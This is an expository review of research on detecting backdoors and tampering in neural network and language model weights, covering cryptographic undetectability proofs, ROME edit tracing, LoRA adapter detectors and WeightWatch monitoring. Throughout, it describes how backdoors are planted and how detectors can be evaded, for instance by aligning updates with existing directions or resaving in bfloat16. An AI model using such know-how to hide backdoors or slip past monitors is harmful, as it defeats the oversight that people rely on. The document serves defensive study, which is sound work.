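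In principle, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's threshold can be calculated from a measured spectrum, because it depends on the spectrum of the unchanged matrix, which needn't be that of pure noise. *The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) does this for real language models by putting the measured singular values of a pretrained matrix into a version of $\varphi$. On a finite list of singular values, $\varphi$ goes to infinity at the largest one, so Xie and Alanwar had to choose how far above that value to evaluate it. Moving the evaluation point from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value changed the threshold by a median factor of 2.2 to 2.4 on five of their seven base models, and by more on the other two. A trained matrix therefore has a threshold in this sense, but it is much less precisely defined than a random matrix's.

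Xie and Alanwar wanted to predict a side effect of LoRA. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues discovered it in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) by comparing the singular vectors of fine-tuned matrices with those of the pretrained ones. After LoRA training, some of the highest-ranking vectors had low cosine similarity to every pretrained singular vector. They named these *intruder dimensions*. In Llama 2 7B, they found intruders in adapters with ranks up to at least 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten vectors, and neither did a LoRA adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics, which suggests that restricting the update to few directions causes them.

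To test their prediction, Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on the seven base models. They added each adapter to its model at 25 different strengths, covering a hundredfold range, and recorded for each matrix the lowest strength at which an intruder appeared. The predicted threshold was within a factor of two of the measured one in 82.2% of 9,840 such scans.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because thresholds within one adapter are similar. Xie and Alanwar report that assigning every matrix its adapter's median measured threshold would have scored 83%. Tests of the adapters at their normal strength give better evidence. In those, the prediction separated matrices with intruders from matrices without them with an average score of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real adapters tended to produce intruders at lower strengths than predicted, typically by a factor of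 1.2 to 1.5.

The visibility of an innocent update varies widely between models. With rank-256 adapters at normal strength, 91% of the adapted matrices in Mistral 7B had intruders, compared with 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama models and none in OLMo-2. A detector based on intruders would have flagged nearly every adapted matrix in Mistral 7B and missed the adapter in OLMo-2 completely, even though the same people trained both adapters with the same recipe.

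When Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned a Qwen and a Llama model, the changes were far below the threshold everywhere. The change to a typical matrix spread over roughly 350 to 400 directions, and its strongest component reached only 0.5% of the critical strength in Qwen and 0.8% in Llama. They also built artificial updates of equal size. Updates concentrated in a random direction produced intruders in every matrix tested, close to the predicted strength. Updates aligned with the matrix's existing top directions produced none at any strength, so a tamperer who knew how the detector worked could exploit this.

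All of these measurements compare a changed matrix with its pretrained version, so none of them is a reference-free test. An analyst who has only the suspect matrix might still be able to estimate the threshold roughly from its spectrum. But an intruder is defined by comparison with the pretrained singular vectors, and the suspect matrix's own vectors can't replace them. The singular vectors of any matrix are perpendicular to each other, so an intruder is at the same angle to the suspect matrix's other singular vectors as they are to one another.

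### Undetectable by queries and undetectable with full weights

So far the limits come from particular statistics, and a better statistic might do better. Cryptographers ask whether any efficient detector could succeed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definition that later work uses. They imagine a client, such as a bank, who pays an outside firm to train a classifier. The honest firm runs an agreed training procedure and returns a model $h$. The dishonest one runs a different procedure, returns a model $\tilde h$, and keeps a secret key that lets it change the classification of an input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector $D$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

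$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\bigr| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

where 1 means an alarm and $n$ is a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. The left side is the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate. The right side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power as $n$ grows. So for large $n$ the detector does almost no better than flagging models at random.

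The definition has two main versions, which differ in what the detector can access. In *black-box* undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In *white-box* undetectability, it gets the complete description of the model, including every weight. The analyst in the downloaded-model example has the weights, so only a white-box result would rule out a test of those weights that works without the original.

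Goldwasser and colleagues proved the black-box version for any training procedure. Their theorem assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. Someone who reads the weights may well notice the backdoor, because the construction does not hide its machinery, but they still cannot efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the honestly trained one.

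The white-box results cover much narrower classes of network. One theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer of cosine units. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, and only the output weights are trained. A backdoor in such a network can stay hidden from an efficient detector that has all the weights and the training data. The dishonest firm leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The theorem requires a technical condition on how clearly the network separates its classes. It also assumes that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve certain problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

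The other white-box result is for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. These networks classify an input by checking whether the average of the hidden units passes a threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues state the result as a claim and sketch a proof. The result assumes the planted clique conjecture, which is that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one with a moderately large hidden group of nodes that all connect to each other. Eggen and colleagues add that the detector's advantage shrinks to zero, but too slowly to count as negligible in the usual cryptographic sense.

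The ReLU result is closely related to the spectral threshold. The backdoor slightly raises the variance of the random weights along one secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. With the right parameters, the change is too weak to push a singular value outside the range expected from random weights. An analyst with unlimited time could still find the backdoor by trying every set of coordinates, but there are more than $10^{80}$ ways to choose 32 coordinates out of 4,096. If the conjecture holds, no shortcut makes the search feasible as the networks grow.

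### From random features to trained networks

Random-feature networks differ greatly from language models, whose layers are all trained. Goldwasser and colleagues considered using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand it. They doubted that the standard form, indistinguishability obfuscation, would be strong enough for a white-box result. It guarantees only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and behave identically.

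*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) compares a backdoored network with an honest one whose developer also obfuscated it before release, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, the paper proves that no efficient detector can tell the two apart, even with white-box access to all the weights. A second theorem covers language models and also assumes a way to hide a secret code inside an ordinary-looking prompt, for example through a pattern of typing errors.

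Both theorems cover full weights and trained models, but the untampered models in them are unlike anything in a public repository. Kalavasis and colleagues obfuscate a network by converting it into a circuit of logic gates, scrambling the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical. An analyst who found such a model would have good reason to suspect it before running any test, because ordinary developers don't release models in this form.

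According to Eggen and colleagues, *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) describes a third construction, which builds cryptographic functions into the weights of transformer language models. No polynomial-time attacker can trigger the backdoor without the secret, even with access to the weights. The result is about finding the trigger and doesn't give full white-box undetectability, so an analyst might see that something odd has been built into the model and still not find out what activates it.

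In a preprint, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that adding random noise to the weights of a pretrained image classifier can make a backdoor undetectable. But the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added, and Eggen and colleagues object that the clean model's weights are then no longer naturally occurring.

The white-box proofs all construct their own distribution of clean models. The randomness comes from untrained features in one proof, the obfuscator in another and added noise in a third, so none of them relies on knowledge of what ordinary training does to weights. The lack of that knowledge makes it hard both to build a reliable detector for trained models and to prove that no such detector exists.

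Eggen and colleagues tried to close this gap with an experiment and a conjecture. They trained two standard image classifiers, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, on four datasets. In each trained model, they found a direction in the activations that separates two classes and strengthened it by changing the weights of one layer. They then computed a faint pattern that pushes an image along that direction. They argue that strengthening the direction adds nothing foreign because it already exists in the clean model. They conjecture that, for some settings, no practical test could reject the hypothesis that the weights are clean often enough to be useful.

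The backdoors sent between 85% and 100% of triggered images to the chosen class, but the contribution of the changed weights varied widely. In one case, the same pattern sent 19% of images to that class in the clean model and 96% in the backdoored one. In another, the rate was already 96% in the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary images often stayed within a point or two of the clean model's, but in the worst case it fell from 93% to 84%, which a client would notice if they had a benchmark score to compare against.

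The evidence for undetectability is weaker. Of the seven defences Eggen and colleagues report, five try to remove the backdoor by pruning, retraining or disturbing the weights, and two try to reconstruct the trigger. None tests whether the weights look clean, which is what the conjecture is about. The conjecture also assumes that the analyst can't train clean models for comparison, so it doesn't cover a baseline like Khilar's. Someone with the original would find the change at once, since the two models differ only in their output layer. Eggen and colleagues say in their limitations that they have no proof, and they don't know how weak the change must be for the conjecture to hold.

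### What the theorems leave open

If their assumptions hold, these theorems prove that for certain networks a backdoor exists that no efficient detector can find, so a general-purpose scanner can't be guaranteed to work against every possible tamperer. The theorems don't show that backdoors made in other ways are hard to find. They also describe what happens as the security parameter grows, and don't give a figure for how well a detector would do on a particular model of a given size.

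Most known attacks on language models use poisoned training data, and the theory is more favourable to the defender for these attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable in their sense, because of existing spectral defences. Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit on attackers in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The theorem covers backdoors whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels, that is, through which examples the attacker pairs with the bad response.

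Kaneko argues that if training on labelled examples installs a trigger rule in a model, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the weights, the same procedure and as many labelled examples can therefore learn the rule as well as the attacker's model did. Poisoning also can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. An attacker who wants a cryptographically protected trigger has to install it another way, such as writing it directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did.

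Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. Kaneko tried two trigger rules of the same form, each depending on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the key made the rule equivalent to a hard cryptographic problem, the defender did no better than chance. The attacker also did no better than chance, because the model never learned the backdoor.

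However, the theorem wouldn't help the company that downloaded the question-answering model. It assumes that the defender already has examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and the company has never seen "Quartz ledger:" in use. As Kaneko notes, the theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor is present. No theorem here establishes whether the weights alone reveal an ordinary poisoned fine-tune, a merged adapter or a ROME edit, so that has to be measured.

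## Experiments that read only the weights

ROME edits have proved the easiest form of language model tampering to find and undo from the weights alone. Each edit changes one fact. For example, GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, normally completes "Huw Edwards, who works for" with the BBC, but after one ROME edit it answers McLaren.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to undo edits like this one without the original matrix, the prompt used for the edit or a list of facts that might have changed. They tested GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each model, ROME alters a single feed-forward matrix in one of the middle layers. If $W$ is that matrix before the edit, the suspect matrix is

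$$W' = W + uv^{\top},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors that ROME computes from the fact and its new answer.

### Undoing an edit by removing the strongest components

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one components, which one can list in order of strength:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Youssef and colleagues reasoned that an edit has to be strong to override what the model has learned, so it should be concentrated in the first few components. Their method drops the first $k$ components and replaces $W'$ with the sum of the rest, which they call a bottom-rank approximation. The method needs no training and no information about the edit.

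They checked this reasoning by comparing the components with the edits they had made. All rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of one vector, so a single cosine similarity measures how well two such matrices line up. The top component's average similarity to the edit was 0.98 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3. The next three components in Llama 3 matched slightly better, at 0.25 to 0.37, so the edit was spread over several components. This is probably because Llama's matrix already has learned components of similar strength, and the edit mixes with them.

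The table shows the results of removing components from 310 edited models of each kind. An answer counts as restored if the model's next token matches the original model's. The last column gives the share of models that still produced the inserted answer at the best setting.

| Model | Restored after removing one component | Best restoration rate | Components removed for best rate | Inserted answer remains |
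|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

The method is better at removing the false answer than at recovering the true one. It also brings the model's full output distribution on these prompts closer to the original's. The mean KL divergence from the original fell from 6.0 to about 0.01 for GPT2-XL and from 9.0 to 1.5 for Qwen. Llama 3 did as well on six standard language tests after the method removed fifteen components as it did before.

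Youssef and colleagues found the best number of components to remove by comparing the results with the original model's answers, which an analyst without the original model can't do. The exact number matters little for ROME edits, because the restoration rate levels off as more components are removed. It matters more for MEND, an editing method in which a separately trained network computes the change. In GPT2-XL, removing one component restored 74% of the answers after MEND edits, but removing three restored only 20%.

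Other editing methods are harder to undo. For MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, the best restoration rates were 55% in Qwen and 75% in Mistral 7B. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that don't affect a chosen set of other facts, which also makes the changes less prominent in the spectrum. To reach their best rates, Youssef and colleagues had to remove 475 components from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL (81% restored) and 2,162 of the 4,096 in each edited matrix in Llama 3 (64%). Removing more than half of a matrix's components may repair an answer, but it does little to locate the edit.

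### Telling an edited matrix from an untouched one

An analyst usually doesn't know whether anybody has edited the model at all. Youssef and colleagues suggest two ways to find out.

For the first, Youssef and colleagues had the model continue 100 passages of encyclopedia text by five tokens each. They repeated this with zero to fifteen top components removed and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. Passages averaged 1.37 different continuations with an unedited GPT-J matrix and 2.46 with edited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. The test does run the model, but it doesn't require guessing which fact was edited. The averages don't show how often the test would be wrong about a single suspect model, and the paper gives no detection or false positive rate.

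The second test uses only the numbers in the matrix. It takes the cosine similarity of every pair of rows and averages them. Row $i$ of the edited matrix is $w_i + u_i v$, so the edit pushes every row along the same line. If the rows have roughly equal length $\ell$, start out almost unrelated and move only a little, the average similarity rises by about

$$\frac{\bar u^{\,2}\,\lVert v\rVert^2}{\ell^2},$$

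where $\bar u$ is the average of the $u_i$. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of the $u_i$ had the same sign, so $\bar u$ was far from zero. The average similarity in GPT2-XL was 0.00009 before editing and between 0.0055 and 0.018 afterwards, depending on the type of fact. In GPT-J it rose from 0.0002 to at least 0.0016.

Llama 3 showed no such rise. About half of its $u_i$ were positive and half negative, so the pushes cancelled out in the average. Squaring each cosine before averaging would prevent the cancellation. But the sum of the squared cosines depends only on the singular values of the matrix after scaling its rows to equal length, and learned structure also affects those values.

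Row similarity is the closest counterpart here to finding a splice in a photograph, because the untouched layers serve as the baseline. An analyst can compute it for the same kind of matrix in every layer and look for an outlier. When Youssef and colleagues plotted it this way for the GPT models, the edited matrices had far higher values than the unedited ones from all layers. However, they didn't compare edited matrices with ones fine-tuned for ordinary reasons, so the false positive rate on published models is unknown. A positive result also wouldn't show bad intent, since developers use the same editing methods to correct outdated facts.

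### Recovering the inserted answer

Once an analyst suspects that a particular matrix was edited, they need to find out what the edit does. Youssef and colleagues built EditScope for this purpose. It trains part of the model to take an edited matrix and output the answer that the edit inserted.

EditScope replaces the usual prompt with five new, meaningless tokens. The researchers put an edited matrix into the model and adjusted the other weights in the same layer until the model responded to the five tokens with the inserted answer. They did this for 600 edited matrices whose answers they knew. Since the tokens were always the same, the model could get the answer only from the matrix.

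On new ROME edits, EditScope gave the right answer 99% of the time for GPT2-XL, 98% for GPT-J, 96% for Llama 3 and 91% for Qwen. On types of fact missing from its training, its accuracy was between 87% and nearly 100%. Knowing the answer narrows the search for the full fact considerably, but the analyst still has to work out who or what the fact is about.

In practice, EditScope still depends on the original weights, because it made every training example by adding an edit to the same clean matrix $W$, giving $W + u_i v_i^{\top}$. It doesn't need $W$ to examine a suspect matrix, but an analyst who has $W$ for making the training examples can simply subtract it from the suspect matrix and obtain the edit exactly. An analyst without $W$ could instead add training edits to the suspect matrix, so every example would also contain the attacker's edit. That might work, but the reported experiments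 don't test it.

The researchers also trained a simpler classifier to recognise the type of fact, such as a birthplace or an employer, and the same dependence applies to it. With two types to choose from, it was right at least 92% of the time in all three models tested. With thirty types, its accuracy fell to 65% for GPT2-XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with under 4% for guessing.

EditScope failed almost completely on AlphaEdit, with an accuracy of 1.9% in GPT2-XL and 2.8% in Llama 3. Youssef and colleagues attribute EditScope's success with ROME mainly to overfitting, because ROME makes the new answer far more probable than necessary. An editing method that avoids this overfitting leaves much less for EditScope to detect.

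### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Removing the top components erases any legitimate corrections along with the malicious edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to remove only selected edits, again without the original model, in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*.

They keep the top components but attach a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every entry of the singular vectors $a_i$ and $b_i$. A gate near 0 suppresses its entry. They then train the gates on prompts about the facts to be reversed. The training pushes the model's predictions toward those of a copy without any of the top components, and encourages the change to act mainly at the last token of the subject's name, where editing methods of this kind typically intervene. After gating, they scale each vector back to its previous length, which they found helps preserve the other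 edits.

Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits in a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. In Llama 3, the reversed model gave the same next token as the original on 76% of the 50 selected facts, up from 28% before reversal. On the 50 facts whose edits they wanted to keep, it agreed with the edited model 84% of the time. Removing all the top components would have lowered that figure to 31%. In GPT2-XL, reversal recovered more of the selected facts (96%) but kept fewer of the other edits (74%). AlphaEdit edits were again harder to reverse, with 50% of the selected facts recovered in Llama 3 and 57% of the other edits kept.

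Overwriting the selected facts with new edits is a simpler and sometimes better alternative. For the same ROME edits, overwriting preserved 91% of the other facts in Llama 3 and 85% in GPT2-XL. But on a second set of facts, it preserved only 47% in GPT2-XL, while the gates preserved 77%.

Neither approach detects tampering. Jiang and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the false facts, and they note that mistakes in identifying them would carry over into the repair. Their target for the selected facts also comes from the bottom-rank method, so their method is likely to recover the original badly wherever the bottom-rank method does.

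### Adapters that arrive as separate files

Fine-tuning changes a model less conspicuously than ROME does, but an analyst who receives a LoRA adapter as a separate file already has the weight difference, which is the product $BA$. The analyst only has to work out whether that change contains a backdoor.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, look for one in the shape of the update. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they compute five statistics, which makes twenty in total. Two of the five measure size: the largest singular value, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kurtosis measures how far the update depends on a few extreme entries. The other two describe how the strength is divided among the singular values:

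$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i \sigma_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

$E$ is the strongest direction's share of the total strength, and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the strength is spread evenly across directions. A rank-16 update with sixteen equal singular values has $E = 0.06$ and $H = 2.77$. If one direction has 70% of the total and the other fifteen have 2% each, $E$ is 0.7 and $H$ is 1.42. The researchers expected backdoors to look more like the second case, because a rule such as "see the trigger, print HACKED" is much simpler than an ordinary task.

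They feed the twenty statistics to a logistic regression, a standard classifier that learns a weight for each statistic. In the current version of the paper, it classifies held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 100% accuracy. An earlier version covered only Llama 3.2 3B and added the four updates together before computing the five statistics. Its classifier reached 97% accuracy, getting 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones right. A rate of one false alarm per fifty clean adapters would produce about 140 false alarms across the 7,051 public adapters that Kliukovkin counted, if all of them were clean.

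In some cases the harmful response can be identified from the update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in one of the Llama matrices and listed the twenty vocabulary tokens it promotes most. When 5% of an adapter's training data was poisoned, a token from the "HACKED" family ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the list usually contained no such token, but the twenty-statistic classifier could still separate these adapters from clean ones.

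### A detector that stops working on a larger model

A second study of adapters is much less encouraging. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that make a model classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to insert unauthorized instructions. In the poisoned adapters, the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes the model classify an injection as harmless. Twenty-five poisoned examples among about 570 were enough to make the phrase work every time on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

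For each adapter, Lelle computed the Frobenius norms of its 196 updates, corrected for matrix size, and then took the standard deviation of these norms. This standard deviation was between 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the clean adapters and between 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the poisoned ones. Every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one, so the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was 1.000. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

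This perfect score comes from thirty poisoned adapters and only four clean ones, and Lelle used those same adapters to choose the statistic from nineteen candidates. The gap between the two groups is narrower than the spread among the four clean adapters. A detector that falsely flags half of all clean adapters would still correctly pass all four one time in sixteen.

On Qwen2.5 7B, the AUC of the same statistic fell to about 0.65. None of the other statistics exceeded 0.70, and the best of them could catch only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one. With fifteen poisoned examples, the backdoor was strong enough that the trigger worked 96% of the time, yet the statistic averaged 0.613 in the same units, no different from its average on clean adapters.

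The random seed, which determines the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, among other things, had a larger effect than the poison. Every adapter that Lelle trained with seed 42, including the clean one, scored higher than every adapter trained with seed 1, including the poisoned ones. Poisoning had shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation of the clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation on the larger one. Testing more clean adapters would measure the variation among them more accurately but wouldn't remove it.

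The useful statistic also changed from model to model. On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the norms was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.56, while their mean perfectly separated the poisoned from the clean among the six adapters Lelle tested. Thresholds didn't transfer between adapter ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. An analyst can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a matching threshold, but setting that threshold requires training clean and poisoned adapters of the same rank.

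Lelle's results also conflict with the idea that backdoors concentrate an update in a few directions. Measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, even on the small model where the norms worked perfectly. In the earlier version of the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, $E$ was one of the two most useful statistics. The two studies differ in tasks, triggers, responses and choice of layers, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A fixed response like "HACKED" may produce a more concentrated update than a change to one label in a classification task that the adapter is learning anyway.

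### What the labelled examples leave out

Both detectors depend on adapters that the researchers already knew to be poisoned or clean. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared the spectral statistics of 2,104 adapters and found that the model family affected these statistics more than poisoning did. Their detector therefore needs a separate set of labelled adapters for each new family.

The choice of clean examples matters even more. The clean adapters in these studies learned ordinary tasks, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that none of the clean models used to evaluate this kind of detector appears to contain a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. For example, a company might train an adapter to answer in a fixed format whenever a message starts with a product code. A detector that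 looks for simple, dominant updates could flag that adapter, because its rule also has a trigger and a simple response. Without such examples in the test, 100% accuracy doesn't show whether the detector recognises backdoors or narrow rules in general.

The same work describes TRACE, which compares an update with known harmful and harmless updates. To detect backdoors activated by triggers, TRACE needed backdoored updates among its references, and even then its average AUC was only 0.72.

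### After the adapter is merged

After an adapter is merged into the base weights, an examiner without the original model can no longer inspect the update separately. Lelle's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much evidence the merge destroys.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the adapters changed the entries of one kind of feed-forward matrix by about 0.000285 on average if they were clean and 0.000293 if they were poisoned. (These are root-mean-square averages.) Suppose the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier example, and are unrelated to the update. The squares then add, and the entries of the merged matrix have a standard deviation of

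$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.000285^2} \approx 0.020002.$$

Adding the clean adapter raises the standard deviation of the matrix's entries by 0.01%, and replacing it with a poisoned one raises it by another 0.0006%. The matrix has about 14 million entries, so even if they were independent random numbers, chance would move their standard deviation by about 0.02%. Both changes are smaller than that, so the norm, which separated Lelle's adapters perfectly, cannot distinguish the poisoned adapter from the clean one here.

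The singular values don't help much either. Even if the entire update lay in a single direction, its strength would be about 1.06, below the threshold of roughly 1.22 for showing up in a random matrix of this shape. Larger adapters can exceed their threshold whether or not they contain a backdoor, as Xie and Alanwar's harmless adapters did in Mistral 7B.

### Traces in the last bits

Number formats can sometimes reveal a change that doesn't show up in the weights' statistics. Developers often release models in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per weight. Converting a bfloat16 number to the more precise 32-bit format adds sixteen zeros at the end. Suppose a tamperer converts a whole model to 32 bits, changes one matrix and saves the file in that format. Every weight in the untouched matrices will still end in sixteen zeros, but only about one in 65,536 changed weights will do so by chance.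 An analyst could immediately find the changed matrix by checking those last sixteen bits.

This argument comes from the number formats, not from an experiment on tampered models. At best, the last bits can show where a careless editor changed the file. The trace disappears if the tamperer saves the model in bfloat16 again, and somebody who merges a harmless adapter in 32 bits leaves the same trace as an attacker. If training or merging has changed every large matrix, there is no untouched part for comparison.

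### Outliers in the final layer

For image classifiers, there is a fast test that needs only the final layer. That layer has a weight vector $w_i$ and a bias $b_i$ for each class, and gives the class a score of $w_i \cdot f + b_i$, where $f$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers found in the image. A trigger shifts the features by some amount $\delta$. For the attacker's class $t$ to win against another class $j$ by a margin $\Delta$, the weights must satisfy

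$$(w_t - w_j)\cdot(f + \delta) + (b_t - b_j) > \Delta.$$

Training can achieve this by making $w_t$ longer, turning it towards $\delta$ or raising $b_t$. Any of these changes may make one class look different from the rest. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, found that the effect varies between attacks. In one model, the target class's weights looked normal on average, but its bias was the largest of any class. Their scanner therefore combines several indicators and compares the result with what they expect from clean models. It caught 97.17% of the more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers in a benchmark, with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and takes about a millisecond per model.

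Most of the classes are unaffected and supply the baseline, as most blocks do in a photograph. A language model's final layer similarly has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, so one could look for unusual rows there or in the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the start of the computation. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens instead of a few classes, and their rows also differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. For example, tokens that hardly appeared in training tend to have unusual rows in clean models as well.

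A more basic problem is that many tampering methods don't change these matrices. ROME changes a feed-forward matrix in the middle of the model. Lelle's adapters changed seven matrices in every layer but left the token embeddings and the final layer unchanged, so no test of those parts could tell a poisoned adapter from a clean one. A backdoor may also have no single target token. For example, a model that starts agreeing with the user after the trigger "Quartz ledger:" gives different answers to different questions.

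Khilar recovers that kind of trigger without running the suspect model, by examining how fine-tuning changed its early layers. But this requires the base model and clean fine-tunes as well as the suspect model's weights.

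## Experiments with the original or a close relative in hand

Subtracting the original's weights removes most of what made the weight-only tests unreliable. In Lelle's adapters for Qwen2.5 1.5B, poisoning changed the standard deviation of a merged matrix by about 0.0006%, too little to detect. Subtraction leaves only the update, where the same poisoning makes a difference of about 3%.

Rounding reduces this advantage. In a merged 16-bit file, the rounding error on a typical weight is about 0.00003, roughly a tenth the size of Lelle's updates. In a 4-bit file, neighbouring values may be 0.006 apart. An analyst who quantizes the original in the same way would then find most weights identical and a few percent off by a full step, so the change would be obvious but most of its detail would be lost.

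Knowing that the weights changed doesn't tell the analyst what the change does. Let $\Delta W$ be the weight difference for a matrix that writes into the residual stream, and let $m$ be the vector of activations that the matrix receives. Splitting $\Delta W$ into rank-one components gives

$$\Delta W\, m = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i .$$

This is what the suspect model adds to the original's output. Each $v_i$ is an input pattern, $u_i$ is the direction the matrix adds when that pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. If a backdoor is one of the stronger effects of fine-tuning, its direction should be near the top of the list.

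### Monitoring the new directions

WeightWatch, which Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) describe in *Watch the Weights*, uses these directions to monitor a model in use. It takes the top twenty $u_i$ from each of two matrices per layer and measures how closely the activations at every token align with them. It records the highest and lowest value for each direction on ordinary conversations, then flags any input with a value outside the recorded range.

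The false positive rate has a simple bound. After $n$ similar inputs, the latest has a $2/n$ chance of setting a new maximum or minimum in any given direction. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so about 256,000 ordinary inputs are enough to keep the rate to about 1% or less.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For eight of them, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For the ninth, it flagged only two thirds. Zhong and Raghunathan think it missed the rest because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations they had used to set the normal range.

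They also tried WeightWatch without the original, using the singular vectors of the suspect model's own weight matrices instead of those of the weight difference. This worked perfectly on some models and was close to guessing on others, and an analyst with one suspect model wouldn't know which kind they had. The test is the most direct measurement here of how much having the original helps.

However, WeightWatch only flags inputs, so the company that downloaded the question-answering model would get no alarm until somebody typed "Quartz ledger:". The directions also don't cover everything a model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 7B, which turned out to use emoji far more than the other two. But they found no direction for politics in OLMo 7B, although roughly 2 to 4% of its fine-tuning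 examples were political.

### Translating a difference into words

To learn what a change does before anyone uses the trigger, an analyst can translate the difference into vocabulary tokens. The simplest way is the *logit lens*, which multiplies a direction by the model's output matrix to give every token a score.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each position. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the texts were unrelated to it. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens decoded from the difference included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

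An agent built on GPT-5 received these results and could also question both models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only ask questions, and it was over thirty times better at identifying specific details. The 33 test models came from seven base models with one to 32 billion parameters.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can learn to favour finance in every context. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace. Most backdoored models also train on many ordinary examples, because they have to behave normally without the trigger. An analyst looking for backdoors may therefore get weaker results than these.

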